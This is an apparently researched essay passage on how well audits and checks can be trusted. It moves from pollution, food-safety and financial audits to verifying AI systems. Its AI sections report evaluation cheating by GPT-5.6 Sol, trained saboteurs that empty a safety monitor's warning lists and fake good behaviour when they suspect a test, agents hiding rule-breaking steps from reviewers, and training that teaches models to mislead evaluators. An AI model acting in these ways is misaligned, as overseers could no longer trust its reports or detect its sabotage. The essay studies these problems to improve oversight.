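Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for filing false reports.

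*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. The researchers changed the audit rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random. To check the audits' accuracy, they had staff from independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning the plants.

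The auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with about 56% of the engineers'.

These figures give a rough false acceptance rate. About 44 of every 100 readings should have failed, but the auditors passed about 29 more than the engineers did. So the auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed, and more if they also failed any that should have passed. This estimate treats the engineers' readings as the truth, although a plant's pollution varies from day to day.

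No single report looked suspicious, because a reading slightly under the limit is believable, but the reports together did. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The clustering alone didn't prove that auditors were making numbers up. But the engineers' measurements ruled out the two other explanations, that plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to obey the law or that the government had set a limit most plants could narrowly meet.

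The price of audits also suggested that auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. This process-focused evidence was enough to cast doubt on the reports as a whole, but it couldn't show which plants were over the limit.

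Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. False reports that a pollutant was within its limit fell by about 80%, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to 5. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

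One weakness in the comparison is that plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their cleaning equipment for the day. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than an engineer who turned up unannounced. But auditors also made appointments under the new rules, and most of the gap still disappeared.

### Interpreting the rule

Inspectors who agree about the facts can still reach different verdicts. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested this with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington. Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. The two took turns conducting inspections, but each scored the restaurant independently.

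*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that two inspectors who saw the same kitchen at the same time cited major items in the health code differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed about the risks to food. For example, two inspectors might agree that a cook is handling chicken dangerously but disagree about which rule that breaks or whether it deserves a citation.

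The 60% is apparently the share of inspections with at least one disagreement, which is much higher than the share of individual judgments that differed. If two inspectors judged 20 items and disagreed about each one only 4.5% of the time, about 60% of their inspections would contain a disagreement. So the inspectors in the study may have agreed about most items. But one citation can change a restaurant's rating, which makes the overall verdict less reliable than the individual judgments.

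Comparing notes made the inspectors more consistent. Ho analysed more than 28,000 inspections they carried out independently and found that the programme increased recorded violations by 17% to 19%. Stanford Lawyer quotes Elias and Ho as saying that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. This brought them closer to their stricter colleagues, but it doesn't prove that the stricter colleagues were right, because inspectors can agree on the same misreading of the code.

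The county also wrote standards for common violations that had been scored inconsistently, and trained inspectors to apply them. Substantial differences remained, so the county designed its restaurant ratings to reduce their effect. It averages the results of four routine inspections and compares each restaurant only with others in its ZIP code. Inspectors mostly work within particular ZIP codes, so a strict inspector lowers the scores of a restaurant and its neighbours together. But a rating no longer means quite the same thing in different parts of the county.

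Disagreement among trained reviewers also makes it harder to check an AI's interpretations. If a reviewer disagrees with an AI about whether something breaks a rule, the AI isn't necessarily wrong, since another trained reviewer might agree with it. A misaligned AI could exploit this by choosing whichever reasonable interpretation suited it each time. Every verdict might be defensible on its own, so people would notice the bias only by comparing many of them.

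### Making sure nothing is missing

A short piece of evidence can prove that a standard was breached, but to confirm that it was met, a reviewer has to check every relevant place. Financial auditors face this problem whenever they approve a company's accounts. The PCAOB inspects some of their audits each year and records a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when an auditor didn't gather enough suitable evidence to support its opinion.

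In the 2025 inspections, the PCAOB recorded such deficiencies in 8% of the audits it examined from the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. BDO and Grant Thornton, two smaller firms that the PCAOB also inspects every year, had rates of 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025.

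A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion. Suppose a company claims to have 10,000 tyres in a warehouse, and its auditor accepts the company's spreadsheet without visiting. The auditor lacks good evidence, but all the tyres may be there. The PCAOB (2026) says in its report on Deloitte that, except in the audits it identifies as having incorrect opinions, a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated. An auditor can also meet every standard and still miss a skilful forgery.

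So the 8% is not the share of Big Four audits that got the accounts wrong. It is also a poor estimate of the share of their audits that are deficient, because the PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection according to risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that the results may not be representative or comparable from year to year. That warning is correct, although the Center speaks for the audit industry, which benefits from it.

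Comparing years is especially difficult now. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024 before it fell to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that random variation explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. Claude did the calculation, and the post's author checked it. Other possible explanations are that the firms improved, the PCAOB chose easier audits, or the PCAOB became more lenient.

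The post's author suspects that the inspectors were lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. But the author admits that this explanation is speculative. The inspection process is confidential, so outsiders can't compare the drafts with the published reports. Readers are left unsure whether either the auditors or their inspectors checked enough.

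Fraud shows the completeness problem more directly, because the people involved often hide the evidence. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers, as reported by professional fraud investigators. In 39% of cases the perpetrators created false paper documents, and in 19% they destroyed or withheld real ones. In only 11% did they not try to conceal the fraud. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and frauds involving false financial statements typically lasted 24.

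Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, while internal audits uncovered 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits about 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, who may know that a supplier doesn't exist or that a manager takes bribes. An outside auditor may not learn either fact even if she examines every invoice she receives.

The 2% figure is external auditors' share of the frauds that somebody discovered and investigated. It doesn't measure the share of all frauds that auditors catch, because nobody knows the total. If a country had 1,000 frauds and investigators learned of 100, 43 of them through tips, tips would account for 43% of the known cases but would have exposed only 4.3% of all the frauds. Even among the known cases, many were thefts too small to matter to the accounts, and external auditors' job is to look for misstatements large enough to matter. Other people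 may also have found some of the frauds before the auditors arrived.

Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud found it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 for those without, and lost less money. The hotlines may not be the reason, because organisations that set them up probably take other precautions too. Still, it makes sense to give people who already know about a breach an easy way to report it. Someone checking an AI's claim that a company follows a rule could ask the company's employees directly.

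### Unable or unwilling?

The Gujarat auditors were mostly capable of reporting the truth. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit under the new ones. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out the possibility that better auditors had simply chosen to join the new scheme. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed. (Money also affected what they could do, because the usual fee was too low to pay for a proper audit.)

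The two explanations are harder to separate in King County. Inspectors who cited more violations after working with colleagues may have understood the code better or become more willing to upset restaurant owners. Later evidence from the county points more clearly to incentives. After the county began displaying ratings at restaurants, its inspectors recorded fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. A separate team that observed restaurants without reporting to their owners found no appreciable improvement in food safety. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors less strict. Inspectors can become more reluctant to impose a penalty when it gives restaurants more reason to behave well.

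Client pressure may explain some deficient financial audits, since companies generally hire and pay their own auditors. But it can't easily explain why BDO and Grant Thornton had so many more deficiencies than the Big Four, because clients pay all six firms. Differences in the firms' skill, staffing or clients could matter, as could differences in how the PCAOB treats them. The inspection results don't show which of these differences matter.

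People therefore can't decide whether to believe an untrusted AI's reports just by testing its competence. A Gujarat auditor might have passed a test on measuring smoke and then invented the next day's readings. An AI might also inspect more accurately when it knows that people have the answers.

### Which remedies worked?

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for rechecking measurements, assigning inspectors at random and paying them independently of the organisation they inspect. But the researchers introduced these changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The changes probably helped each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have kept hiring lenient ones. With a higher fee alone, auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

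The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and rechecks, is weaker. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning more for accuracy, after falling at the same plants during the first. Later, engineers also began rechecking plants under the old rules, and auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked at those plants became more accurate there. Duflo and colleagues consider this second result tentative.

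Rechecking only a fifth of the readings could work because false reporting was routine. If an auditor invented ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the engineers had an 89% chance of rechecking at least one. This method would work much less well against an AI that lied about only one important breach, just as sampling patches would probably miss a single planted flaw.

More accurate reports also reduced average pollution at the plants under the new rules, but almost entirely at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to clean up because an accurate report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants with readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those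 against plants slightly over it.

The researchers estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they say these figures are far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Two years may have been too short for that.

Random assignment and independent pay should carry over fairly well to inspections by AIs. A company that can choose among several AI inspectors has an incentive to pick the most lenient, whether or not the AIs care about money, and the businesses selling the inspectors have an incentive to please their customer. Rechecking is harder to carry over. The engineers usually arrived within a couple of weeks, while the same chimney was still producing smoke, and they could use the same instruments as the auditors. Someone who suspects that a developer broke a rule during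 a training run last year can't measure it again and has to rely on whatever records the developer kept.

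## Can people check an AI's verdict that another AI system meets a safety standard?

People can confirm many of the findings behind such a verdict, but they usually can't confirm the verdict itself. For example, they can read a conversation in which a model lied to a user. But to accept that a model meets the standard, they have to assume that the AI inspector looked in the right places and that the model behaved normally during the inspection.

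Suppose a standard requires a developer to keep logs of what its model does, to add safeguards if the model could carry out long hacking projects alone, and to release only models that don't deceive their users. An AI inspector reads the developer's documents to find out about the logs, sets the model some hacking tasks, and talks to it in hundreds of invented situations. It then reports that the developer meets the standard. Some parts of this report are much easier for a person to check than others.

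### Documents

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models judge documents the same way people with legal training do. They used the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems such as those that score people's credit or help decide whom to hire. Little real documentation is public, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. They steered about a third towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

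Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers reviewed the excerpts. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers call this moderate. Some of the disagreement came from one unusually harsh reviewer and one unusually lenient one, and without them the figure would have been 0.786. Ratings could also span the whole scale, as with one credit-scoring system that was rated 1, 5 and 5.

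The researchers then gave ten AI models the same task and compared their ratings with the median of the three human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Other models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, rated 54% of the excerpts above the median and only 2% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less generous, but its ratings matched the reviewers' less well in other respects.

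Newer models may well do better, but a model can match the reviewers' median rating and still be wrong. The median for the disputed credit-scoring system was 5, so a model that rated it 5 would have earned full marks, although one of the three reviewers thought the system very unlikely to comply. The reviewers may also have missed some breaches. They gave 154 ratings of 4 or 5, but only about 120 of all their ratings were for systems that the researchers had steered towards compliance. At least about 34 of the high ratings therefore went to systems that were supposed to break the rule. Either the language model sometimes failed to write a real breach into the excerpt, or the reviewers didn't notice it.

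Later studies also measure AIs by their agreement with people. *PASTA* (2026) tests a tool that rates AI systems against several policies. It uses the median rating of three hired lawyers, each with six to ten years of practice, as the correct answer. Adding the tool to the panel of lawyers made the panel's ratings more consistent. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which covers evidence for the EU's code of practice on AI, AI graders agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. These results support using AIs to save reviewers time, but they don't show how often people and AIs make the same mistake.

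Products built for this kind of work aren't always better than general-purpose ones. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested five specialised assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act, and only two consistently beat the general-purpose systems they were compared with. An AI marked the answers using criteria that experts wrote. The questions covered the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, without the amendments that entered into force in July, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant knew the current law.

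The assistants had to cite the articles behind each answer, so a person can look up an article and decide whether it supports the answer. She is less likely to notice an important article that the assistant left out. Arguing with the assistant is a poor substitute for looking things up, because a model may abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it, which is why Virgolin and colleagues included a round of such doubts in their test.

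None of these studies tested whether the documents were true. In the AIReg-Bench experiment, the systems didn't exist, so the reviewers could only judge the descriptions. If a developer's documents describe six months of logs, a person still has to see the logs to confirm they exist. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might also write their documents to get a favourable assessment from an AI.

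### Tests of capability

If a model breaks into a test computer, the record proves that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the model may have had poor instructions or bad luck, or failed on purpose. The verdict "This model isn't capable enough to need the safeguards" is based on such failures, so an inspector can't be sure it is correct.

Even a success can be hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate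 depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't need them under METR's usual method, but it would under either of the other two methods, even though all three use the same attempts at the same tasks.

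METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model steals the answer. This seems sensible because the model hasn't done the task, but it makes the model look less capable than it is if it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success can make the model look more capable than it is. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model.

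A person can check part of this by reading the record of an attempt and deciding whether the model cheated. But she can't be sure that METR caught every case, and if some cheating passed for honest work, even 11.3 hours could be too high. She also can't learn from the records which row of the table a safety standard should use. The people who write the standard have to choose that row, preferably before they know the results.

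The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. But according to The Decoder, only five were meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few results could change a high estimate substantially.

METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but readers can't fully reproduce it. OpenAI supplied those test scores. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions,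 but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests of behavior

Researchers can test auditors of AI behavior on planted problems, as they do with code reviewers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposes a game in which one team trains a model to have a problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. According to Anthropic, human research teams played this game with a model that had a hidden goal and had learned to keep it secret.

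Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching misaligned models, presents this exercise as somewhat encouraging because several fairly independent methods could reveal important facts about the model that ordinary conversation didn't. For example, auditors could examine patterns inside the model's neural network, or prompt it to write as someone other than an AI assistant. The essay acknowledges that the circumstances were relatively favorable. It is also hard to measure how often human auditors succeed, because they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and there are too few experts for a large experiment.

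AI auditors can play the game many times from the same starting point. Anthropic built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for looking inside it. The agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used the game while developing the agent.

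When such an agent reports finding nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal. If one model in ten has a hidden goal, and the agent finds 42% of them with no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has one only from 10% to about 6%. The training-data search and one of the tools for looking inside the model were also key to winning, and an inspector who can only chat with a model would have neither.

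When the agent does find something, people can often confirm it themselves. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often and tested the idea. Anyone with access to the model can check this by asking it what to drink. Asking a model whether it has a hidden agenda is much less useful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviors, including hidden loyalties, that the models don't confess to when asked.

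Anthropic's other agents did better, but they had different jobs. One wrote tests for a behavior a researcher had already named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. Another held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

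Anthropic released *Petri*, a public tool for this kind of search, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, while the model under test responds. Another AI, the judge, scores the transcript for deception and other bad behavior.

People who examined the judges' work found that the scores depended partly on the judge. GPT-5 gave several of OpenAI's own models better behavior scores than other judges did, and o4-mini systematically gave worrying transcripts milder scores. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic says its judge can miss subtle misbehavior and flag harmless behavior, and that Petri is no substitute for careful human review.

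In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much human review adds. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. Bowman, who does the human part of Anthropic's pre-release audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly.

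The AI auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always pointed out the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarized thousands of them. The average scores didn't help much, because the harmless versions also behaved erratically. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behavior.

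In one transcript, a user asks a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The saboteur replaces the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reports that the monitor is fixed. A programmer can see the problem by reading the change.

This experiment is good evidence that a skilled person can catch AI saboteurs that don't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train these models to conceal their sabotage, and they expect that a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Bowman also missed some evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert backdoors, but this didn't come up during the game.

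Bowman also had to trust the AI auditor to some extent. Reading 2,100 transcripts in two hours would have left him less than four seconds for each, so he used the auditor's scores to choose which to read. This worked because the scores for individual transcripts were good. A misaligned auditor could give the most incriminating transcripts low scores, and a person who started with the highest-scoring ones might never reach them. Reading some transcripts at random would help, but it is a slow way to find rare behavior.

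The same is true of real audits that rely on AI to sort the evidence. When Anthropic examined OpenAI's models, its agent produced thousands of simulated interactions, and researchers assessed them using both Claude's summaries and their own reading.

An AI system can also deceive an honest AI auditor. Anthropic (2026) monitored 1,601 attempts by AI agents to do alignment research and excluded the 2.4% in which it detected cheating. In some of the excluded attempts, an agent hid a step that broke the rules so that an automated reviewer would approve its method.

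### When a model recognises a test

A test of behavior is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of the tasks it believes are real. If it believes all 1,000 tasks in a test are real, it will almost certainly sabotage at least one. If it recognises 95% of them as tests and behaves well in those, only 50 are left, and there is about a 60% chance that it sabotages none of them and the inspector reports 1,000 tests without sabotage.

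Tests written by AIs can be easy to recognize as tests. When people went through Petri's transcripts, they found messages dated 2024, so a newer model could tell they weren't live. The AI that played the user also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked almost six times as many questions per message. Anthropic was working on a filter for unrealistic scenarios but expected it to help only moderately. Anthropic also thought some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behavior were slightly too low because the model had noticed it was in a test.

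One saboteur model that Treutlein and colleagues trained reasoned explicitly about this possibility. In a simulated conversation, an employee ordered it to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the order was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. A person who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior. Because this model was trained to be a saboteur, the example isn't evidence that ordinary models plan this way, but METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in.

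Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In some of Petri's scenarios, models tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents they had read described this as harmless. Anthropic suspects that the models thought the scenario was fictional and acted as whistleblowers because the story seemed to call for it. A transcript like this records what the model did in the test, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real company.

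METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

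Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more optimistic. It says that no single method is reliable enough, but predicts that half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human ability. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and the parts of its neural network that people can interpret, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from tests. The essay also says that researchers had seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that clearly would have escaped thorough testing.

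This is a reasonable argument for using many methods, but the lack of known failures only weakly supports it, because a model that fooled every test could go unnoticed. The methods may also fail together if most of them depend on the model not recognising a test. The essay also says the approach will probably become less reliable once AIs reason about safety much better than people do.

Monitoring a model's real work after release avoids the problem of the model recognizing a test, but by then it may be able to do real harm. Testing before release is still worthwhile if people remember that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment, as Anthropic said in August 2026.

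### Who will do the checking?

METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI gave it access. Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. Under its new law, SB 315, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance.

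Checking whether an AI system meets a safety standard is different from deciding whether it is safe. DLA Piper (2026) explains that developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report their risk assessments and serious incidents to the state. Each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor might find that a company did everything it promised, even though its promises were too weak to prevent a disaster. It is easier to check whether a company kept its promises than whether they were adequate, but a favourable report on the first question is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

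The developer also hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. Illinois does have detailed requirements for auditors' competence, for screening out conflicts of interest, and for publishing the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems. This could matter as much as the audit, since tips have uncovered far more workplace frauds than external auditors have.

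California and New York had no such audit requirement when Illinois passed its law. In September, California's governor signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can judge whether an AI system complies with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

The register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would compromise their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

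A register's evidence about an auditor's process can't show whether a particular report is correct. Any AI the auditor uses also needs to be checked, even if she is independent of the developer. If she audits Anthropic with Petri and has a Claude model judge the transcripts, she is relying on the company's own tool and AI to select which transcripts she reads.

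## What changes when the work has been selected to pass the check?

A check that catches most honest mistakes can fail badly on work that someone selected, or training shaped, to pass it. A reviewer's overall false acceptance rate averages over many kinds of flaw, and selection changes how common each kind is.

In one of the code review experiments, 35% of reviewers missed the SQL injection and 79% missed the unchecked number. If programmers made the two mistakes equally often, reviewers like these would pass about 57% of the flawed code. If a saboteur wrote the flawed code and used only unchecked numbers, equally skilled reviewers would pass 79% of it. A saboteur with hundreds of kinds of flaw to choose from might find one that almost nobody catches.

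An AI's work can be selected to pass a check even if the AI has no bad intentions. Carlsmith compares three employees: one who makes mistakes without thinking about the performance review, one who wants a good review, and one who secretly wants the company to fail. An AI trained on people's approval resembles the second, because training strengthens whatever earned approval, even when the approval was undeserved. A scheming AI resembles the third.

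Selection can also improve the work, since the easiest way to pass a good check is often to do the job properly. It does the most damage when the check is weak or the job is so hard that it is easier to get bad work past the check than to do good work.

### How much of the accepted work is bad?

Someone who relies on accepted work needs to know how much of it is bad. That depends on the checker's error rates and on how much bad work comes in. Let p be the share of submitted work that is bad, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then:

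bad share of accepted work = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose a checker passes 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. A careful AI submits 1,000 pieces, of which 50 are bad. The checker accepts 15 of the bad pieces and 855 of the 950 good ones, so about 1.7% of what she accepts is bad. Another AI submits 1,000 pieces, of which 900 are bad. With the same error rates, she accepts 270 of the bad pieces and 90 of the 100 good ones, so 75% of what she accepts is bad.

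To get from 75% back down to 1.7%, she would have to cut her false acceptance rate by a factor of 171, from 30% to less than 0.2%. *NOVA* (2026) includes a simple model in which false acceptances fall as the checker spends more effort on each piece, and recommends more effort when more of the incoming work is bad. If doubling the effort halved her false acceptance rate, she would need 171 times as much effort per piece. If halving the rate took four times the effort, she would need more than 29,000 times as much. Human reviewers could not realistically increase their effort by either amount.

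### Repeated attempts

An AI can get bad work past a checker who passes only 5% of it by submitting many variants. If it submits 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A weaker check takes fewer attempts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a check wrongly accepts a quarter of the time, and at least one of three independent tries succeeds with probability 37/64, or about 58%.

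The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If the reviewer recognises the same flaw every time, 20 variants are no more likely to get through than one, and the figure is far too high. It could also be too low, because an AI that learns from each rejection can succeed more often than one that varies its work at random.

Experiments with AI-written code and mathematics show a related problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models retry programming tasks until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find which accepted solutions were wrong. A larger share were wrong when the models were allowed more attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where more of the models' solutions were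 wrong.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed the researchers' usual check. Of the answers accepted on the model's second attempt, 28% were wrong. This rose to 35% for answers accepted on the third or fourth attempt and 49% for those accepted on the fifth to eighth. Two AI judges caught far fewer of the errors, marking 24% and 13% of the answers in that last group as wrong.

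A low pass rate is therefore a warning that much of the accepted work may be bad. Suppose a check never rejects good work and passes 10% of bad work. If half of an AI's submissions pass, about 11% of the accepted ones are bad. If only one in eight passes, about 78% are bad. The reviewer can notice a low pass rate without identifying any bad work herself, but only if she sees the failures. If the AI tests its work privately against a copy of the check and submits only what passes, its recorded pass rate will be high even if most of its attempts failed.

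A check can withstand a lot of selection if its designers plan for it, at least when nobody is trying to defeat it. *BRIDGE* (2026) considers developers who choose updates to a predictive model from a long list of candidates, some of which look better only by luck. As the list grew to as many as 11,249 candidates, a naive rule for accepting updates was wrong about 13% to 28% of the time. A rule designed for this problem was wrong at most 1.7% of the time on four of the five groups of data, and 3.4% on the fifth when the list was longest.

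If a patch has ten flaws and the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each, she catches all ten only about 35% of the time. But she will almost certainly catch at least one, so a saboteur who plants ten flaws runs a large risk of exposure. How much this helps depends on whether she then distrusts the whole patch or just corrects the flaws she found and installs it.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

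If three reviewers each pass 30% of bad work, make independent mistakes, and can each reject a piece alone, together they pass only 2.7%. Majority votes can also work, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives a formula for how many independent checks they need when each check wrongly accepts bad work at most a third of the time. With 20 bad candidates, 137 checks on each are enough to keep the chance of accepting any of them below 1%, and with 2,000 candidates, 221 are enough. People couldn't do this many checks for every patch, but automated checkers might be able to.

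But reviewers can share gaps in their knowledge, like the people who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. Suppose a quarter of the bad work contains a flaw that none of the three reviewers knows about. Each reviewer still passes 30% of the bad work, but together they now pass about 25%, not 2.7%. If the AI's training or its own planning favors work that gets through, such flaws will become more common, and if all the bad work contains them, the three reviewers will pass all of it.

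*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that adding judges to a majority vote raises the false acceptance rate if most wrong answers fool most judges. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of passing a particular wrong answer, a majority of three passes it about 65% of the time.

Adding more tests may do little to prevent wrong choices when the tests are based on a false idea of what the program should do. In *Verification Trap* (2026), AI checkers chose among 64 candidate programs using tests they had written from such a false idea. Using more than five of these tests reduced the share of wrong choices by about three percentage points at most, and in some cases not at all.

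### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured how selecting work for approval affects people's judgement. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models. In RLHF, developers typically collect people's judgements, train one model to predict them, and then train another to produce work that the first scores highly.

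One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The researchers tried two scoring models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The other task was to write programs, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed two simple tests because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

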